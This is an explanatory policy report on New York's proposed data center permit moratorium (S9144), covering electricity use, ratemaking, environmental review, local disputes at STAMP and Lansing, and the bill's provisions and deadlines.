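# New York's Proposed Three-Year Moratorium on New Data Centers (Senate Bill S9144)

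## Data centers, electricity and who grants permits in New York

New York Senate Bill S9144 would stop state agencies and local governments from issuing permits for new data centers of 20 megawatts or more for at least three years. State Senators Liz Krueger and Kristen Gonzalez introduced it on 6 February 2026, and Assemblymember Anna Kelles sponsored the Assembly version, A10141. In June both houses passed a one-year pause instead of the three-year one, and in July Governor Kathy Hochul imposed a narrower pause by executive order. As of early December 2026, she had neither signed nor vetoed the legislature's bill. Much of the argument is about how much electricity the new sites will use and whether households will pay for the equipment that serves those sites.

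### What a data center uses

A data center is a building or campus of computer servers that stores and processes data. Some belong to the company whose data they hold, and others rent out space or computing time. The largest are called "hyperscale", a term with no settled definition. Industry analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service in *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) use it only for sites that have at least 5,000 servers and draw more than 100 megawatts (MW), while New York's executive order sets the threshold at 50 MW. Traditional data centers use between 10 and 25 MW, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). S9144's 20 MW threshold falls within that range, so the bill would cover some facilities that have little to do with AI.

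AI has made new data centers larger mainly because of the chips it runs on. Central processing units, which handle ordinary computing, draw roughly 150 to 350 watts each in data centers. AI work relies on graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many calculations at once and can draw up to 700 watts each. Developers train large models on hundreds or thousands of GPUs together and run them near full capacity. The Congressional Research Service describes a test in which eight GPUs averaged 93 percent of capacity while training a model for eight hours. An April 2025 estimate put the power needed to train a single large model at 25.3 MW, which is above S9144's threshold. New hyperscale sites range from 100 to 1,000 MW.

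Servers run day and night, and an outage interrupts every customer who depends on them, so operators want a constant supply of electricity and keep backup generators on site. Operators must also cool the servers. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026) puts cooling at about 40 percent of a data center's electricity use, citing the consultancy Deloitte. That looks high for the biggest new sites, since the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* gives a range from about 7 percent at efficient hyperscale centers to over 30 percent at less efficient ones.

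Cooling systems that consume water can remove heat faster. The Congressional Research Service cites an IEA estimate that a 100 MW data center in the United States consumes roughly 530,000 gallons of water a day, averaged across cooling methods. Only about 190,000 gallons of that are consumed on site, so figures for "water use" can differ almost threefold depending on whether they include off-site consumption.

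### Megawatts, megawatt-hours and households

Power is the rate at which a site uses electricity at one moment, and energy is the amount it uses over time. A megawatt measures the first; a megawatt-hour (MWh) is one megawatt kept up for an hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so a 20 MW data center running at full load all year uses:

20 MW × 8,760 hours = 175,200 MWh

The average residential customer in New York used 571 kilowatt-hours a month in 2024, or 6,852 a year, according to the federal Energy Information Administration's *2024 Average Monthly Bill* table. A megawatt-hour is 1,000 kilowatt-hours, so 175,200 megawatt-hours would supply about 25,600 households for a year at that rate.

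Actual use would be lower, because no site runs at its maximum every hour. A site's load factor is its average demand divided by its peak demand. At an illustrative load factor of 80 percent, the same site would use 140,160 MWh, as much as about 20,500 households.

The number of homes equivalent to a given amount of power also depends on where the homes are. The Congressional Research Service equates 100 MW with about 80,000 American homes, using a national average of 10,566 kilowatt-hours a year per home. New York homes use about a third less, so 100 MW is equivalent to nearly 128,000 of them.

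Data centers used 192 million MWh in 2024, or 4.7 percent of U.S. electricity, according to a Department of Energy study that Lawson and colleagues summarize. The study projected that this share would reach 9.5 to 15.3 percent by 2030. The wide range reflects how uncertain future demand is, and a study prepared for an environmental group found that such projections tend to be too high.

### Connecting to the grid

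The grid consists of power plants, high-voltage transmission lines and the local distribution lines that reach most customers. The New York Independent System Operator (NYISO) runs the state's high-voltage grid and its wholesale market, in which power plants compete to sell electricity. A federal regulator oversees NYISO's rules. Utilities such as Con Edison deliver the power and bill customers for it, at rates the state's Public Service Commission (PSC) must approve. The Department of Public Service (DPS) is the PSC's staff agency and does much of its analysis.

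Most data centers buy electricity from the local utility. A developer can instead contract with a particular power plant, which still delivers over the grid, or build its own plant. According to an industry database cited by Lawson and colleagues, a quarter of planned data center capacity was to have its own power source, but only 2.2 percent of that announced power was running by mid-2026.

A developer applies to connect a data center to the grid through the utility or, for large connections to the high-voltage system, through NYISO. Engineers then study whether existing lines and substations can carry the new load, or the power the data center would draw, and what upgrades it would need. Projects that have applied are listed in the interconnection queue. Many are never built because financing fails or because a developer has applied in several places for a single facility, so the megawatts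 in a queue are a poor forecast of demand.

The wait can still be long. The Rockefeller Institute of Government (2026) reported that a 300 MW project in Tonawanda, near Buffalo, was on hold in June 2026 because of a backlog at NYISO. New grid equipment, where needed, typically takes several years longer to build than the data center.

### How one large customer changes what others pay

When a utility asks for new rates, the PSC decides how much money the utility may collect in total, then divides that sum among rate classes, which are groups of customers who pay under the same rules, such as households or large industrial users. The division broadly follows the costs each class causes. Billing costs, for instance, depend on the number of customers, while the cost of wires depends heavily on peak demand, because utilities have to build for the busiest hours.

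A new data center adds costs, but it also adds a customer to share the old ones. Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year on its wires, serves a peak demand of 1,000 MW and spreads the cost evenly over each megawatt. A 100 MW data center then applies to connect. (The numbers are invented, and real rates are more complicated.)

| Situation | Yearly cost | Peak demand | Cost per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
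| Before the data center | $100 million | 1,000 MW | $100,000 |
| It connects and needs $5 million a year in upgrades | $105 million | 1,100 MW | $95,455 |
| It connects and needs $20 million a year in upgrades | $120 million | 1,100 MW | $109,091 |
| The utility builds the $20 million upgrades and the project is canceled | $120 million | 1,000 MW | $120,000 |

Other customers gain if the upgrades cost less than $10 million a year and lose if they cost more. The worst case is a canceled project, which leaves what regulators call stranded costs. The PSC can guard against these losses by putting data centers in a separate rate class or making them pay for upgrades in advance.

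The Public Service Commission (PSC) has less control over wholesale power prices. Extra demand can push up the market price of power when supply is tight, and that price affects every customer's bill. The evidence on whether data centers have raised household bills is mixed. In early 2026, the PSC opened a proceeding on how large loads should connect to the grid, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig reported in *New York State Public Service Commission Initiates New Proceeding* (2026). The proceeding also covers how grid costs are divided.

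### Permits and environmental review

Local and state agencies share authority over data center permits in New York. The city, town or village decides whether its zoning allows a data center, reviews the site plan and issues the building permit. In Massena, near the Canadian border, the local planning board has been reviewing a 635 MW proposal. The state's Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) handles permits for air pollution and large water withdrawals. Air permits matter even for a site that runs on grid power because of its backup generators. The Massena plan includes 316 diesel generators.

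S9144 would stop both DEC and local permits for new data centers. The governor's order applies to DEC permits but not to local ones, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New York Executive Order Pauses Discretionary Data Center Permitting* (2026).

Both kinds of decision can trigger the 1975 State Environmental Quality Review Act (SEQRA). The act requires state and local agencies to study a project's environmental effects before they use their discretion to undertake, fund or approve it. One agency takes the lead and determines whether the project may do significant environmental harm. If not, it issues a "negative declaration" and the review ends. Otherwise the project needs an environmental impact statement, which covers the likely effects, the alternatives and ways to reduce the harm. The agency then issues written findings with its decision.

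A town cannot approve a site plan until this process is over. An application is not "complete" until the agency has issued a negative declaration or accepted a draft impact statement, according to training material from the New York Department of State (2019). This definition became important in July 2026, when the governor's order exempted applications that DEC had already deemed complete.

The legislature amended SEQRA in May 2026. Agencies now have one year after a lead agency is chosen to decide whether a project needs an impact statement, and generally two more years to finish one for a permit application, according to *New York Enacts Substantial Reforms to SEQRA* (2026) by the law firm Sive, Paget & Riesel. The new exemptions are mostly for housing, parks and public infrastructure.

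A generic environmental impact statement (GEIS) examines a whole class of projects or a policy, whereas an ordinary impact statement examines one project on one site. The state regulation *Generic environmental impact statements* allows a GEIS to be based on conceptual information and hypothetical scenarios. A GEIS matters in practice because it can set conditions for later projects. One on data centers might, for example, limit noise and water use. A developer who stayed within those limits could need little or no further SEQRA review, but would have to write a supplement if the site raised a problem the GEIS had not covered. A GEIS can identify cumulative effects that separate reviews miss, such as several sites drawing on the same transmission line, but it is weaker on effects specific to one location.

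### The state climate law

The Climate Leadership and Community Protection Act (CLCPA) of 2019 limited the state's greenhouse gas emissions to 40 percent below the 1990 level by 2030 and 85 percent below it by 2050. These limits were in force when the senators introduced S9144. In May 2026 the legislature in effect replaced the 2030 limit with a 60 percent cut by 2040, and only "to the maximum extent feasible and cost effective" (Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, *New York State Amends the Climate Leadership and Community Protection Act*, 2026). It kept the 2050 limit. Hochul had argued that the old limits would sharply raise energy prices. Kelles, the Assembly sponsor of the data center bill, called the change "disappointing and embarrassing" (Ajasa and Garber, *State Budget Thrashes Landmark Climate Law*, 2026).

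The CLCPA also set targets of 70 percent renewable electricity in 2030 and a zero-emission electricity system by 2040, which appear in New York Public Service Law's *Establishment of a renewable energy program*. Because the 2030 target is a percentage, new demand raises the amount of renewable power needed to meet it. The 20 MW site in the example above, at full load, would require another 122,640 MWh of renewable power a year. The state was already falling short. French (2025), in *New York defers on renewable targets*, described the 2030 goal as out of reach, although the PSC had declined to make that official. The PSC may temporarily suspend or modify the program after a hearing if it finds that the program impedes safe and adequate service. The Coalition for Safe and Reliable Energy petitioned for such a hearing in January 2026.

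### How a New York bill becomes law

A legislator introduces a bill in the Senate or the Assembly, where it receives a number and goes to a committee. Sponsors can amend it, and each amended version, or print, gets a letter, so the first revision of S9144 is S9144A. A companion bill usually moves through the other house. Both houses must pass identical text before the bill can go to the governor.

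The New York Constitution's *Action by governor on legislative bills; reconsideration after veto* gives the governor ten days after receiving a bill, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. If she does neither in that time and the legislature is still in session, the bill becomes law. Two-thirds of the members of each house can override a veto. After the legislature's final adjournment, a bill dies unless the governor approves it within 30 days. Letting a bill die this way is called a pocket veto.

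The governor's ten-day period to act on a bill often starts months after the vote. Reinvent Albany, a watchdog group, reports in its guide *The Bill Passed* that, by long-standing informal agreement, the legislature holds most bills until the governor asks for them, and that contentious bills tend to be sent last, sometimes on New Year's Eve. The group found that bills delivered from 22 December onward fall under the 30-day rule. It doubts that this is constitutional, because the legislature has not formally adjourned since the 1970s, but it found no record of the legislature challenging the practice in court.

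The governor can also negotiate a "chapter amendment", in which she signs the bill after legislative leaders promise to pass a second bill that changes it. The negotiations are private, and the changes may correct a wrong reference or gut the original. Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* describes the deal as a handshake with no legal force. Most chapter amendments pass between January and March, and the first bill is law as written until the governor signs the second. If she signs a bill at the end of 2026, it would be up to a newly elected legislature to pass the promised changes.

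## Before February 2026: new projects and the first calls for a pause

New York had paused permits for energy-intensive computing once before. In November 2022, Governor Hochul signed a law that stopped the state from issuing certain permits for cryptocurrency mining and ordered a study of the industry. Senator Krueger, who later introduced S9144, was one of the law's sponsors. The environmental law group Earthjustice called the law the first of its kind in the nation.

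### The 2022 pause on cryptocurrency mining

Bitcoin and some other digital currencies depend on "proof of work", in which computers race to solve puzzles and the winner earns new coins for confirming a batch of transactions. The puzzles get harder as more computers join, so the race uses more electricity. A miner can avoid buying electricity from a utility by setting up next to a power plant and drawing power from it directly, an arrangement known as "behind the meter".

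The law applied only to fossil-fuel plants that supplied miners in this way. The New York State Senate's *AN ACT to amend the environmental conservation law* (2021) barred DEC for two years from approving new air permits for these plants. DEC could still renew an existing permit, unless the renewal would let the mine use more electricity. Miners who bought power from the grid could carry on as before. Hochul said that she supported the bitcoin industry and that state law still allowed mining with hydro, wind or solar power, according to New York NOW's *NY Will Try to Find Out if a Controversial Type of Crypto*.

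The same law required DEC to prepare a generic environmental impact statement on proof-of-work mining. It had to cover the number and location of the mines, their electricity sources, emissions and water use, the public health effects, and the economic costs and benefits. DEC also had to take comments on a draft for 120 days, hold hearings in eight regions and publish the final statement within a year of the law taking effect. The law took effect on 22 November 2022, according to New York State's *N.Y. Envtl. Conserv. Law § 19-0331* (2022), so the final statement was due by 22 November 2023.

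On that date DEC had not settled what the study would cover. It took comments on a draft outline, or "scope", until 9 February 2024 and announced the final scope that April (NYS DEC, 2024). The pause ended in November 2024. The draft study came out in May 2025, about 18 months after the final version was due. That autumn Earthjustice and 27 environmental organizations submitted comments urging DEC to finish as soon as possible (Reinvent Albany, 2025). As of early December 2026, three years after the deadline, DEC does not appear to have issued a final version.

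DEC had little data for the study because miners did not have to report their electricity demand, and it found usable public information on only 11 operations, according to Arnold & Porter's *Cryptic No More* (2025). DEC assumed that all 11 used proof of work and ran at full capacity, and estimated their emissions at three million metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. This figure could be too high because of the full-capacity assumption, or too low because DEC may have missed some mines. The draft listed policy options ranging from disclosure of energy sources to a ban, but the pause had ended by the time legislators could read them.

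This history is awkward for both sides of the data center debate. A pause with a fixed end date can expire before the study is ready, as this one did. A pause that lasts until the study is finished avoids that problem but can run long if the agency is slow.

The law also did not close the best-known plant of this kind, Greenidge, which burns gas on the shore of Seneca Lake and mainly powers a bitcoin mine. The state refused to renew the plant's air permit in 2022, citing the climate law, but the plant kept running while its owner fought the decision. French and Zhang (2025) reported in *Hochul administration approves permit deal for gas-powered cryptocurrency miner* that, under a November 2025 settlement, the plant can operate for at least five more years if it cuts its emissions.

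Greenidge has since moved toward AI. In July 2026 it renamed itself Vulcan Infrastructure and Power and said it would develop the site as a data center, according to *Upstate NY crypto mine seeks to become data center* (Misdary, 2026). It has asked for 200 MW from the grid, nearly twice the capacity of the existing mine. Some of the mine's opponents now oppose data centers too. Yvonne Taylor of Seneca Lake Guardian, which campaigned against the mine, endorsed S9144 on the day it was introduced.

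### The STAMP project in Genesee County

The Science, Technology and Advanced Manufacturing Park (STAMP) is an industrial site in the town of Alabama, between Buffalo and Rochester. Its developer is the Genesee County Economic Development Center (GCEDC), a local agency that offers tax breaks to attract employers. The site borders the Tonawanda Seneca Nation's reservation.

In early 2025 GCEDC was considering three rival data center proposals. More than two dozen speakers told its staff at hearings that data centers were noisy, used too much energy and threatened watersheds, The Batavian reported. GCEDC chose the proposal from Stream US Data Centers, a Dallas company, and approved it that March. In a press release carried in Video News Service's *GENESEE COUNTY/GCEDC Board approves $6.3 billion Data Center in Alabama* (2025), the agency promised 122 jobs paying $80,000 to $120,000 a year and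 $218.4 million in local revenues.

The Nation and the Sierra Club sued GCEDC in July 2025, arguing that its approvals were legally flawed. GCEDC withdrew the approvals in September, and the plaintiffs dropped the case but kept the right to sue again. Stream soon proposed a complex more than twice as large and closer to the Nation's forest, the Big Woods. *Stop the STAMP Data Center on Seneca Land* (Global Justice Ecology Project, 2026) contains a statement giving the Nation's account of these events.

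Both the investment and the incentives for the second version grew. Stream at first planned to invest over $11 billion, according to Orleans Hub's *Stream Data Center at STAMP offers ‘generational revenue’ for Genesee County*, and sought $774 million in incentives, according to Ground News' *STREAM U.S. Seeks $774 Million in Incentives for Data Center Project*. By March 2026, The Real Deal (2026) put the investment at $19.4 billion and the tax subsidies at about $1.4 billion. The table compares those later figures with the power capacity and tax breaks that Data Center Dynamics reported for the first version.

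| | First version, March 2025 | Second version, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 900,000 square feet | 2.2 million square feet |
| Power | about 250 MW | 500 MW |
| Investment | $6.3 billion | $19.4 billion |
| Tax breaks sought | $471.6 million | about $1.4 billion |
| Permanent jobs | 122 | 125 |
| Tax breaks per permanent job | $3.9 million | about $11 million |

The project roughly tripled in cost and gained three permanent jobs. The two subsidy figures may not cover the same taxes, since the first counts only sales and mortgage taxes. Cost per job is also a harsh measure for an industry that employs few people once construction ends. The subsidies are tax breaks rather than cash payments, so local governments lose a great deal of revenue if Stream would build without them, but none if it would not.

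Supporters point to other benefits. Mark Masse, who heads GCEDC, told the regional business group GRE that the project would create more than 6,000 construction jobs, bring new revenue to local governments and schools, and let the Monroe County Water Authority sell more water. Stream's representative had earlier given a figure of about 1,000 construction workers. The company expected to pay about $18 million a year in sales tax on its electricity, split between the county and the state.

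At full load, 500 MW is about as much electricity as 640,000 average New York homes use. But the Nation objects mainly over land. It says that building STAMP upstream of its woods and waterways violates the 1794 Treaty of Canandaigua, which guarantees the Haudenosaunee (the confederacy that includes the Seneca) the "free use and enjoyment" of their lands. The Nation wants the state to stop subsidizing the site and halt all further permits there, so a temporary pause would not meet its demands.

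Opponents also distrusted the agency in charge. GCEDC was leading the environmental review of a project in its own industrial park, and it collects a fee when it arranges incentives. That fee would be $146 million, according to the *April 8 Update and Call to Action* from NY Renews, which sides with the opponents. In a December 2025 press release carried by NY Renews (2025), residents and the Nation asked DEC to take over as lead agency. A statewide review could address their complaint, because a state agency would set standards that did not depend on a county's hopes for revenue.

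The fight continued after S9144 appeared. At least 300 people came to a GCEDC hearing on 19 March 2026 that ran past midnight, and by the opponents' count only two speakers supported the project. The Sierra Club (2026) filed comments against the site plan that spring, while the town's planning board was reviewing it. In July the hydrogen company Plug Power said its $142 million sale of STAMP land to Stream would go ahead, with a final deadline the following March (Ashley, 2026, *Plug Power announces land sale to Stream Data Centers*). Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* reported that the governor's staff expected her July order to affect the project if it still needed discretionary DEC permits. The Nation said in November that there had been no votes on the second version. The project was still a proposal on 4 December, when Compute Forecast covered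 it in *New York Banned Data Centers—Except This Massive Project*.

### The Lansing project on Cayuga Lake

The dispute in Lansing, a town in the Finger Lakes region, is also about reusing an old power plant site. TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner that has moved into AI data centers, wants to redevelop the former Cayuga plant, also known as Milliken, in a project it calls Lake Hawkeye. The local news site FingerLakes1.com put the project's size at 150 MW in *Pressure builds on Hochul to sign broader data center bill* (2026), while the opposition group FLX Strong put it at 300 MW in a November press release, readMedia's *VICTORY* (2026). Both figures are far above S9144's threshold.

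Public money has been less of an issue here than at STAMP. FLX Strong's release details the group's complaints, most of which concern the lake and the land around it, and does not mention a subsidy. The group says TeraWulf would clear more than 40 acres of wooded hillside, blast into bedrock in places and run a new power line through wetlands. It says more than 30 acres of new hard surfaces would send polluted runoff into the lake. It also expects the added demand to raise electricity prices.

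Trust was also a problem. According to FLX Strong, TeraWulf officials promised in 2025 that the project would need no diesel generators and no water from the lake. On 27 April 2026, the company told the town planning board that it planned to install six diesel generators and to use up to 700,000 gallons of lake water a day, supplied by the local water system, for cooling on very hot days. The generators would have a combined capacity of 15 MW, enough to back up only a small part of the site. Both plans contradict what residents say they had heard the year before.

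By the end of September 2026, a majority of Lansing's Town Board was leaning toward banning data centers rather than regulating them (*Lansing moves toward data center ban as TeraWulf debate reaches turning point*, 2026). TeraWulf went to court, alleging that the town had mishandled its public records requests and broken open-meetings rules (*TeraWulf takes Lansing to court over records requests*, 2026). TeraWulf's project has local support. Speakers at a crowded hearing on 17 November argued about economic benefits as well as environmental risks, and the planning board took neither side (*Lansing could ban data centers tonight after packed public hearing*, 2026).

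The next day the Town Board voted 3–2 to prohibit data centers and cryptocurrency mines. But a group of landowners had filed a protest petition, and if it qualifies under state law, the zoning change needs four votes, according to *Lansing votes 3–2 for data center ban* (2026). FLX Strong says TeraWulf submitted the petition and calls the four-vote rule undemocratic. The outcome was still in doubt when TeraWulf held an open house on 1 December, according to *Lansing residents press TeraWulf on Cayuga Lake data center* (2026).

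TeraWulf says the governor's order will not stop the project, but FLX Strong considers this unclear. *New York reviews AI data centers* (2026) notes that the order leaves zoning to the towns. In Lansing, a vote by five local officials may therefore matter more than the state's pause.

### From local fights to a statewide demand

In December 2025, more than 50 New York groups called for a full moratorium on approving and building new data centers, citing energy and water use and rising utility bills. The environmental organization Food & Water Watch coordinated the effort as part of a wider campaign. In *NY Legislators Introduce Strongest Data Center Moratorium Bill in the Country* (2026), it describes itself as the first group in the country to have sought a nationwide moratorium.

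The coalition wanted to stop all new data centers, however they were powered. This went much further than the 2022 law, which covered only cryptocurrency mining powered in one way. Miners could avoid that law by buying electricity from the grid. Beyond the two local disputes, the coalition could also point to large projects proposed across the state. As of July 2025, 29 of them, with a combined demand of 6,055 MW, were waiting to connect to New York's grid (S&P Global, 2026). They averaged about 209 MW each, roughly ten times the threshold S9144 would set. Not all of these were data centers or certain to be built, but NYISO had warned that rapid growth in large loads and a shortage of new power plants that can run on demand could together threaten reliability in the coming decade.

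Hochul instead said in her January 2026 State of the State address that data center developers should "pay their fair share for the power they use". At about the same time, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, proposed that data centers cover the full cost of their usage. Under this approach, construction could continue and the state would try to keep the cost off other customers' bills. The PSC's proceeding on large loads addresses part of that problem.

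Charging developers would protect households from paying for a new substation or for a project that developers later cancel. It would do less about wholesale power prices and would not directly address noise, lake water or the Tonawanda Seneca Nation's treaty claim. A pause would delay all of these effects, but also the investment and tax revenue that Genesee County was hoping for. It would not by itself settle how to divide the costs once building resumed. Krueger, Gonzalez and Kelles introduced their bill about three weeks after the governor's speech.

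## What Senate bill S9144 would do

Krueger and Gonzalez introduced S9144 on 6 February 2026, and it went to the Senate's Committee on Environmental Conservation. Kelles introduced A10141 on 9 February, and it went to the Assembly committee of the same name. The text of A10141 on the New York State Senate's website matches S9144 except for the heading.

The bill begins with ten findings about electricity, climate, land, water and waste, which explain its purpose but impose no requirements. The rest adds an article to the Environmental Conservation Law, which contains the ban on permits and DEC's duties, and section 66-x to the Public Service Law, which sets out the PSC's duties. The ban lasts until both agencies have done their work.

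### Which data centers the bill covers

The bill text published by the New York State Senate covers sites "capable of using twenty megawatts of electricity or more" whose main purpose is data processing, storage or transport, web hosting, streaming support or a related service. For related services, the bill refers to code 518210 of the North American Industry Classification System, which government statisticians use to sort businesses by what they do.

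To measure a site's power, the bill adds up all the buildings and equipment on one site, or on sites that are "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected", if the same company owns or operates them. Companies under common control count as one company, and the number of tenants makes no difference. Applied to some invented sites, the definition works like this:

| Site | Power that counts | Does the ban apply? |
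|---|---|---|
| One 15 MW building | 15 MW | No |
| Two adjacent 15 MW buildings with one owner | 30 MW | Yes |
| Two adjacent 15 MW buildings, each owned by a different subsidiary of one company | 30 MW | Yes |
| Two adjacent 15 MW buildings with different owners but one operator | 30 MW | Yes |
| Two adjacent 15 MW buildings with unrelated owners and operators | 15 MW each | No |
| One 30 MW building rented out to ten companies | 30 MW | Yes |
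| Two 15 MW buildings with one owner, in different towns | 15 MW each | Probably not |

The rule on adjacent sites stops a developer from escaping the ban by splitting a campus into small buildings or putting each building under a separate company. The last row is uncertain because the bill does not define "otherwise connected". Two distant buildings might count as connected if they share a private power line, or perhaps even a fiber-optic cable.

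The word "capable" means that the ban depends on a site's maximum demand rather than its average. A 20 MW data center with a load factor of 80 percent averages 16 MW, and the ban would still apply to it. But the bill gives no method for measuring the maximum. If a developer builds space for 30 MW of servers but requests only 19 MW from the utility, either figure could count as the building's capability.

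The ban could also block data centers built in phases. If a company already runs a 15 MW building and wants to add a second 15 MW building next door, the two would form a 30 MW data center. The company probably could not get permits for the second building, even though the ban would not have applied to the first.

The bill mentions AI in its findings but not in its definition of a data center. The ban therefore covers a 20 MW site that hosts hospital records or streams films, as well as one that trains AI. It would most likely also cover a university supercomputer of that size. It would not cover a factory with a large server room, because data processing is not the factory's main purpose. The bill does not mention cryptocurrency mines, but mining is arguably a form of data processing. Unlike the 2022 mining law, the ban applies regardless of the source of the electricity.

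In a May memo against the bill, business groups pointed out that data centers also support telemedicine, online shopping, banking and government services (Capital Region Chamber's *Memo in Opposition to S9144 A10141 data center moratorium* (2026)). The bill's definition does cover data centers that provide these services. But the ban would leave all existing data centers running, and developers could still build new ones below 20 MW. That size may suit a regional hosting company but would be of little use to the developers in NYISO's queue, whose projects averaged about ten times the limit.

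### The ban on permits

The central clause forbids "new permits of any kind" for siting, building or starting to operate a data center. It applies to the state and its agencies, local governments, and public benefit corporations, which include many of the state's public authorities. A town could not approve a site plan or issue a building permit, and DEC could not issue an air permit for backup generators. The bill has no hardship waiver or exemption for particular users, so the ban would apply even to a new data center for the state's own computing.

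Agencies could still review applications, because the ban covers only issuing permits. A town could also reject a project or prohibit data centers altogether, as Lansing's board later voted to do. Developers could buy land and order equipment, and they could request a grid connection because neither NYISO nor a private utility is a state agency. Developers who had spent three years preparing might therefore rush to apply when the ban ended, just as DEC began to apply new rules.

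The ban would apply to "all permits pending or filed after" the effective date, so a developer who had applied earlier but had not yet received a permit would have to wait until the ban ended. If S9144 had become law in the spring of 2026, the 635 MW proposal in Massena and the second STAMP proposal would both have had to wait for the permits they lacked. Agencies could still approve projects that were nearly ready in the 30 days between the bill becoming law and taking effect.

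The bill could severely affect half-built data centers. DLA Piper's *New York proposes moratorium on data center permits* (2026) concludes that the bill leaves existing permits in force but blocks any further permits that an unfinished data center needs. For example, a developer who has a building permit but is still waiting for DEC's air permit for the generators could keep building but could not get the air permit. Few customers would trust their data to a site without backup power.

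The bill could keep even a finished data center from opening. A new building in New York generally needs a certificate of occupancy from the local government before anyone can use it. Whether this certificate is a "permit" under the original bill is arguable, but the ban explicitly extends to the start of operations, so a cautious town might refuse to issue one. The owner would then have to pay for an idle building for more than three years. The June Act exempts projects that have started construction, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor’s Approval*, but S9144 does not.

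### DEC's study and rules

DEC would have to prepare a GEIS on data center development in New York, in consultation with DPS and the grid operator, NYISO. The study would cover at least these subjects:

- the number, size, capacity and location of existing data centers, current proposals and expected growth
- how much electricity data centers use, which sources it comes from, and how they affect bills, the interconnection queue, transmission and reliability
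- how much water they take, lose to evaporation and discharge, and how this affects water rates
- the land they occupy, the farmland they affect, and land values and property taxes within ten miles
- greenhouse gases, air and water pollution, and noise at regular intervals out to half a mile from the property line
- electronic waste and how operators dispose of it
- the laws and regulations that already deal with these effects

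Much of this requires data about individual sites. For example, DEC would have to report each data center's greenhouse gas emissions and noise level. But the bill does not require operators to give DEC any information, and the lack of such a requirement hampered DEC's cryptocurrency study. DEC would know more about data centers that hold air permits, but a permit sets limits on pollution and does not show how much electricity the servers use.

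The study could also leave out smaller sites. The bill defines a "data center" as a facility of at least 20 MW, so a survey of "current data centers" would not have to count a 12 MW building. DEC could still include such buildings, because the bill's list of subjects to study is only a minimum.

DEC may base its growth projections solely on data available when the law takes effect, though it may also take later changes into account. Using only the earlier data would spare it from starting again each time a developer announces or cancels a project, and might make the study easier to defend in court. But rules issued in 2029 could then rest on projections from 2026, and the industry is changing quickly. The planned power of the STAMP project, for example, roughly doubled in a year.

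The public would have at least 120 days to comment on the draft. DEC would have to hold at least one in-person hearing in each of nine regions that together cover the state.

After the study, DEC would issue regulations meant to minimize energy use, pollution, noise and water use "to the greatest possible extent". The regulations would also require data centers to get a minimum amount of their electricity from renewable sources and energy storage, on or off the site. The bill gives no figures for these requirements, so DEC would decide most of the substance of the rules, including how loud a data center may be and how much renewable power it must use.

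These aims can conflict. Cooling systems that evaporate water often use less electricity than systems with chillers and fans, so a rule that minimized water use could raise electricity use. The bill does not rank the aims. The best balance might differ between a site on a small stream and one on Lake Ontario, and DEC would have to decide whether to set one standard for the whole state.

The regulations could also apply to existing data centers. The permit ban covers only siting, construction and the start of operations, but the bill's instructions to DEC refer to "data centers" in general. The operator of an existing 25 MW site would keep its permits during the ban and might then have to meet new noise or energy standards.

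### What the PSC would have to do

The PSC would have 18 months after the bill became law to publish a report on how data centers affect electricity and gas rates for homes, businesses and industry. The report would review the existing rules and consider whether data centers should have their own rate class. It would also examine what operators can do to limit their effect on rates without more government spending. The PSC would have to accept comments on a draft for at least 120 days.

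The PSC would then issue orders making data centers bear "all costs" of their electric and gas service. These include the cost of new power plants, transmission lines and local wires. They also include increases in the prices of natural gas, oil and wholesale electricity, and in prices in the capacity market, where power plants earn money for being available when demand is high.

The business groups object in their memo that large customers already pay, directly or indirectly, for the local equipment they need, and that these costs are not passed on to other customers. They also argue that new customers can lower general rates by sharing fixed costs. The signers, who include the Data Center Coalition and the utility National Grid, have an interest in the outcome, but a utility is also well placed to know how it charges for connections. Even if the groups are right about local equipment, the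 clause would still change a lot, because paying for a substation does not compensate other customers for higher market prices.

A hypothetical example shows how large the market-price charge could be. Suppose other customers buy 10 million MWh a year, and a 100 MW data center running at full load raises the wholesale price from $50 to $51 per MWh.

Extra cost to other customers: 10,000,000 MWh × $1 = $10 million a year

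Electricity the data center uses: 100 MW × 8,760 hours = 876,000 MWh a year

Charge needed to cover the extra cost: $10 million ÷ 876,000 MWh = $11.42 per MWh

The data center would pay about 22 percent more than the market price, although it had raised that price by only 2 percent. The extra payment is so large because the price increase applies to every megawatt-hour that everyone else buys.

Calculating the real charge would be much harder. Wholesale prices also change with the weather, fuel prices and power plant closures, so the PSC would need a model of what prices would have been without the data center. When several data centers open in the same year, it would have to divide the increase among them. A data center's effect on fuel prices would be even harder to calculate, because gas trades across state lines and data centers elsewhere affect its price too. Developers might also argue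 in court that a charge based on wholesale prices intrudes on federal authority over the wholesale market.

The PSC must also "minimize" the impact of data centers on rates, and "impact" could mean a decrease as well as an increase. The utility in the earlier example spends $100 million a year on wires for 1,000 MW of demand, or $100,000 per megawatt. If a 100 MW data center connects and pays only for the $20 million a year in upgrades it needs, other customers still pay $100,000 per megawatt. If it also pays an equal share of the old costs, they pay $90,909 per megawatt. The first outcome has the smallest possible impact because rates don't change, but the second is better for households. The sponsors presumably meant increases, and a court or the PSC would probably read the clause that way, but the wording allows either reading.

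The New York State Assembly's *A10141 Summary* describes these orders as concerning "new data centers". The bill's text does not contain that limit, so the PSC could also apply the charges to existing sites of 20 MW or more.

### How long the ban would last

The bill uses slightly different starting points for its deadlines. Some run from the day it becomes law and others from the day it takes effect, 30 days later. If the governor had signed it on 1 July 2026, the dates would have been:

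| Step | Wording in the bill | Date |
|---|---|---|
| The ban begins | 30th day after the bill becomes law | 31 July 2026 |
| PSC publishes its final report | no later than 18 months after the bill becomes law | by 1 January 2028 |
| DEC publishes the final GEIS | no sooner than 18 months after the bill becomes law | 1 January 2028 or later |
| PSC issues its orders | no sooner than three years after enactment | 1 July 2029 or later |
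| DEC issues its regulations | no sooner than three years after the effective date | 31 July 2029 or later |
| Permits resume | 90 days after both agencies have acted | 29 October 2029 or later |

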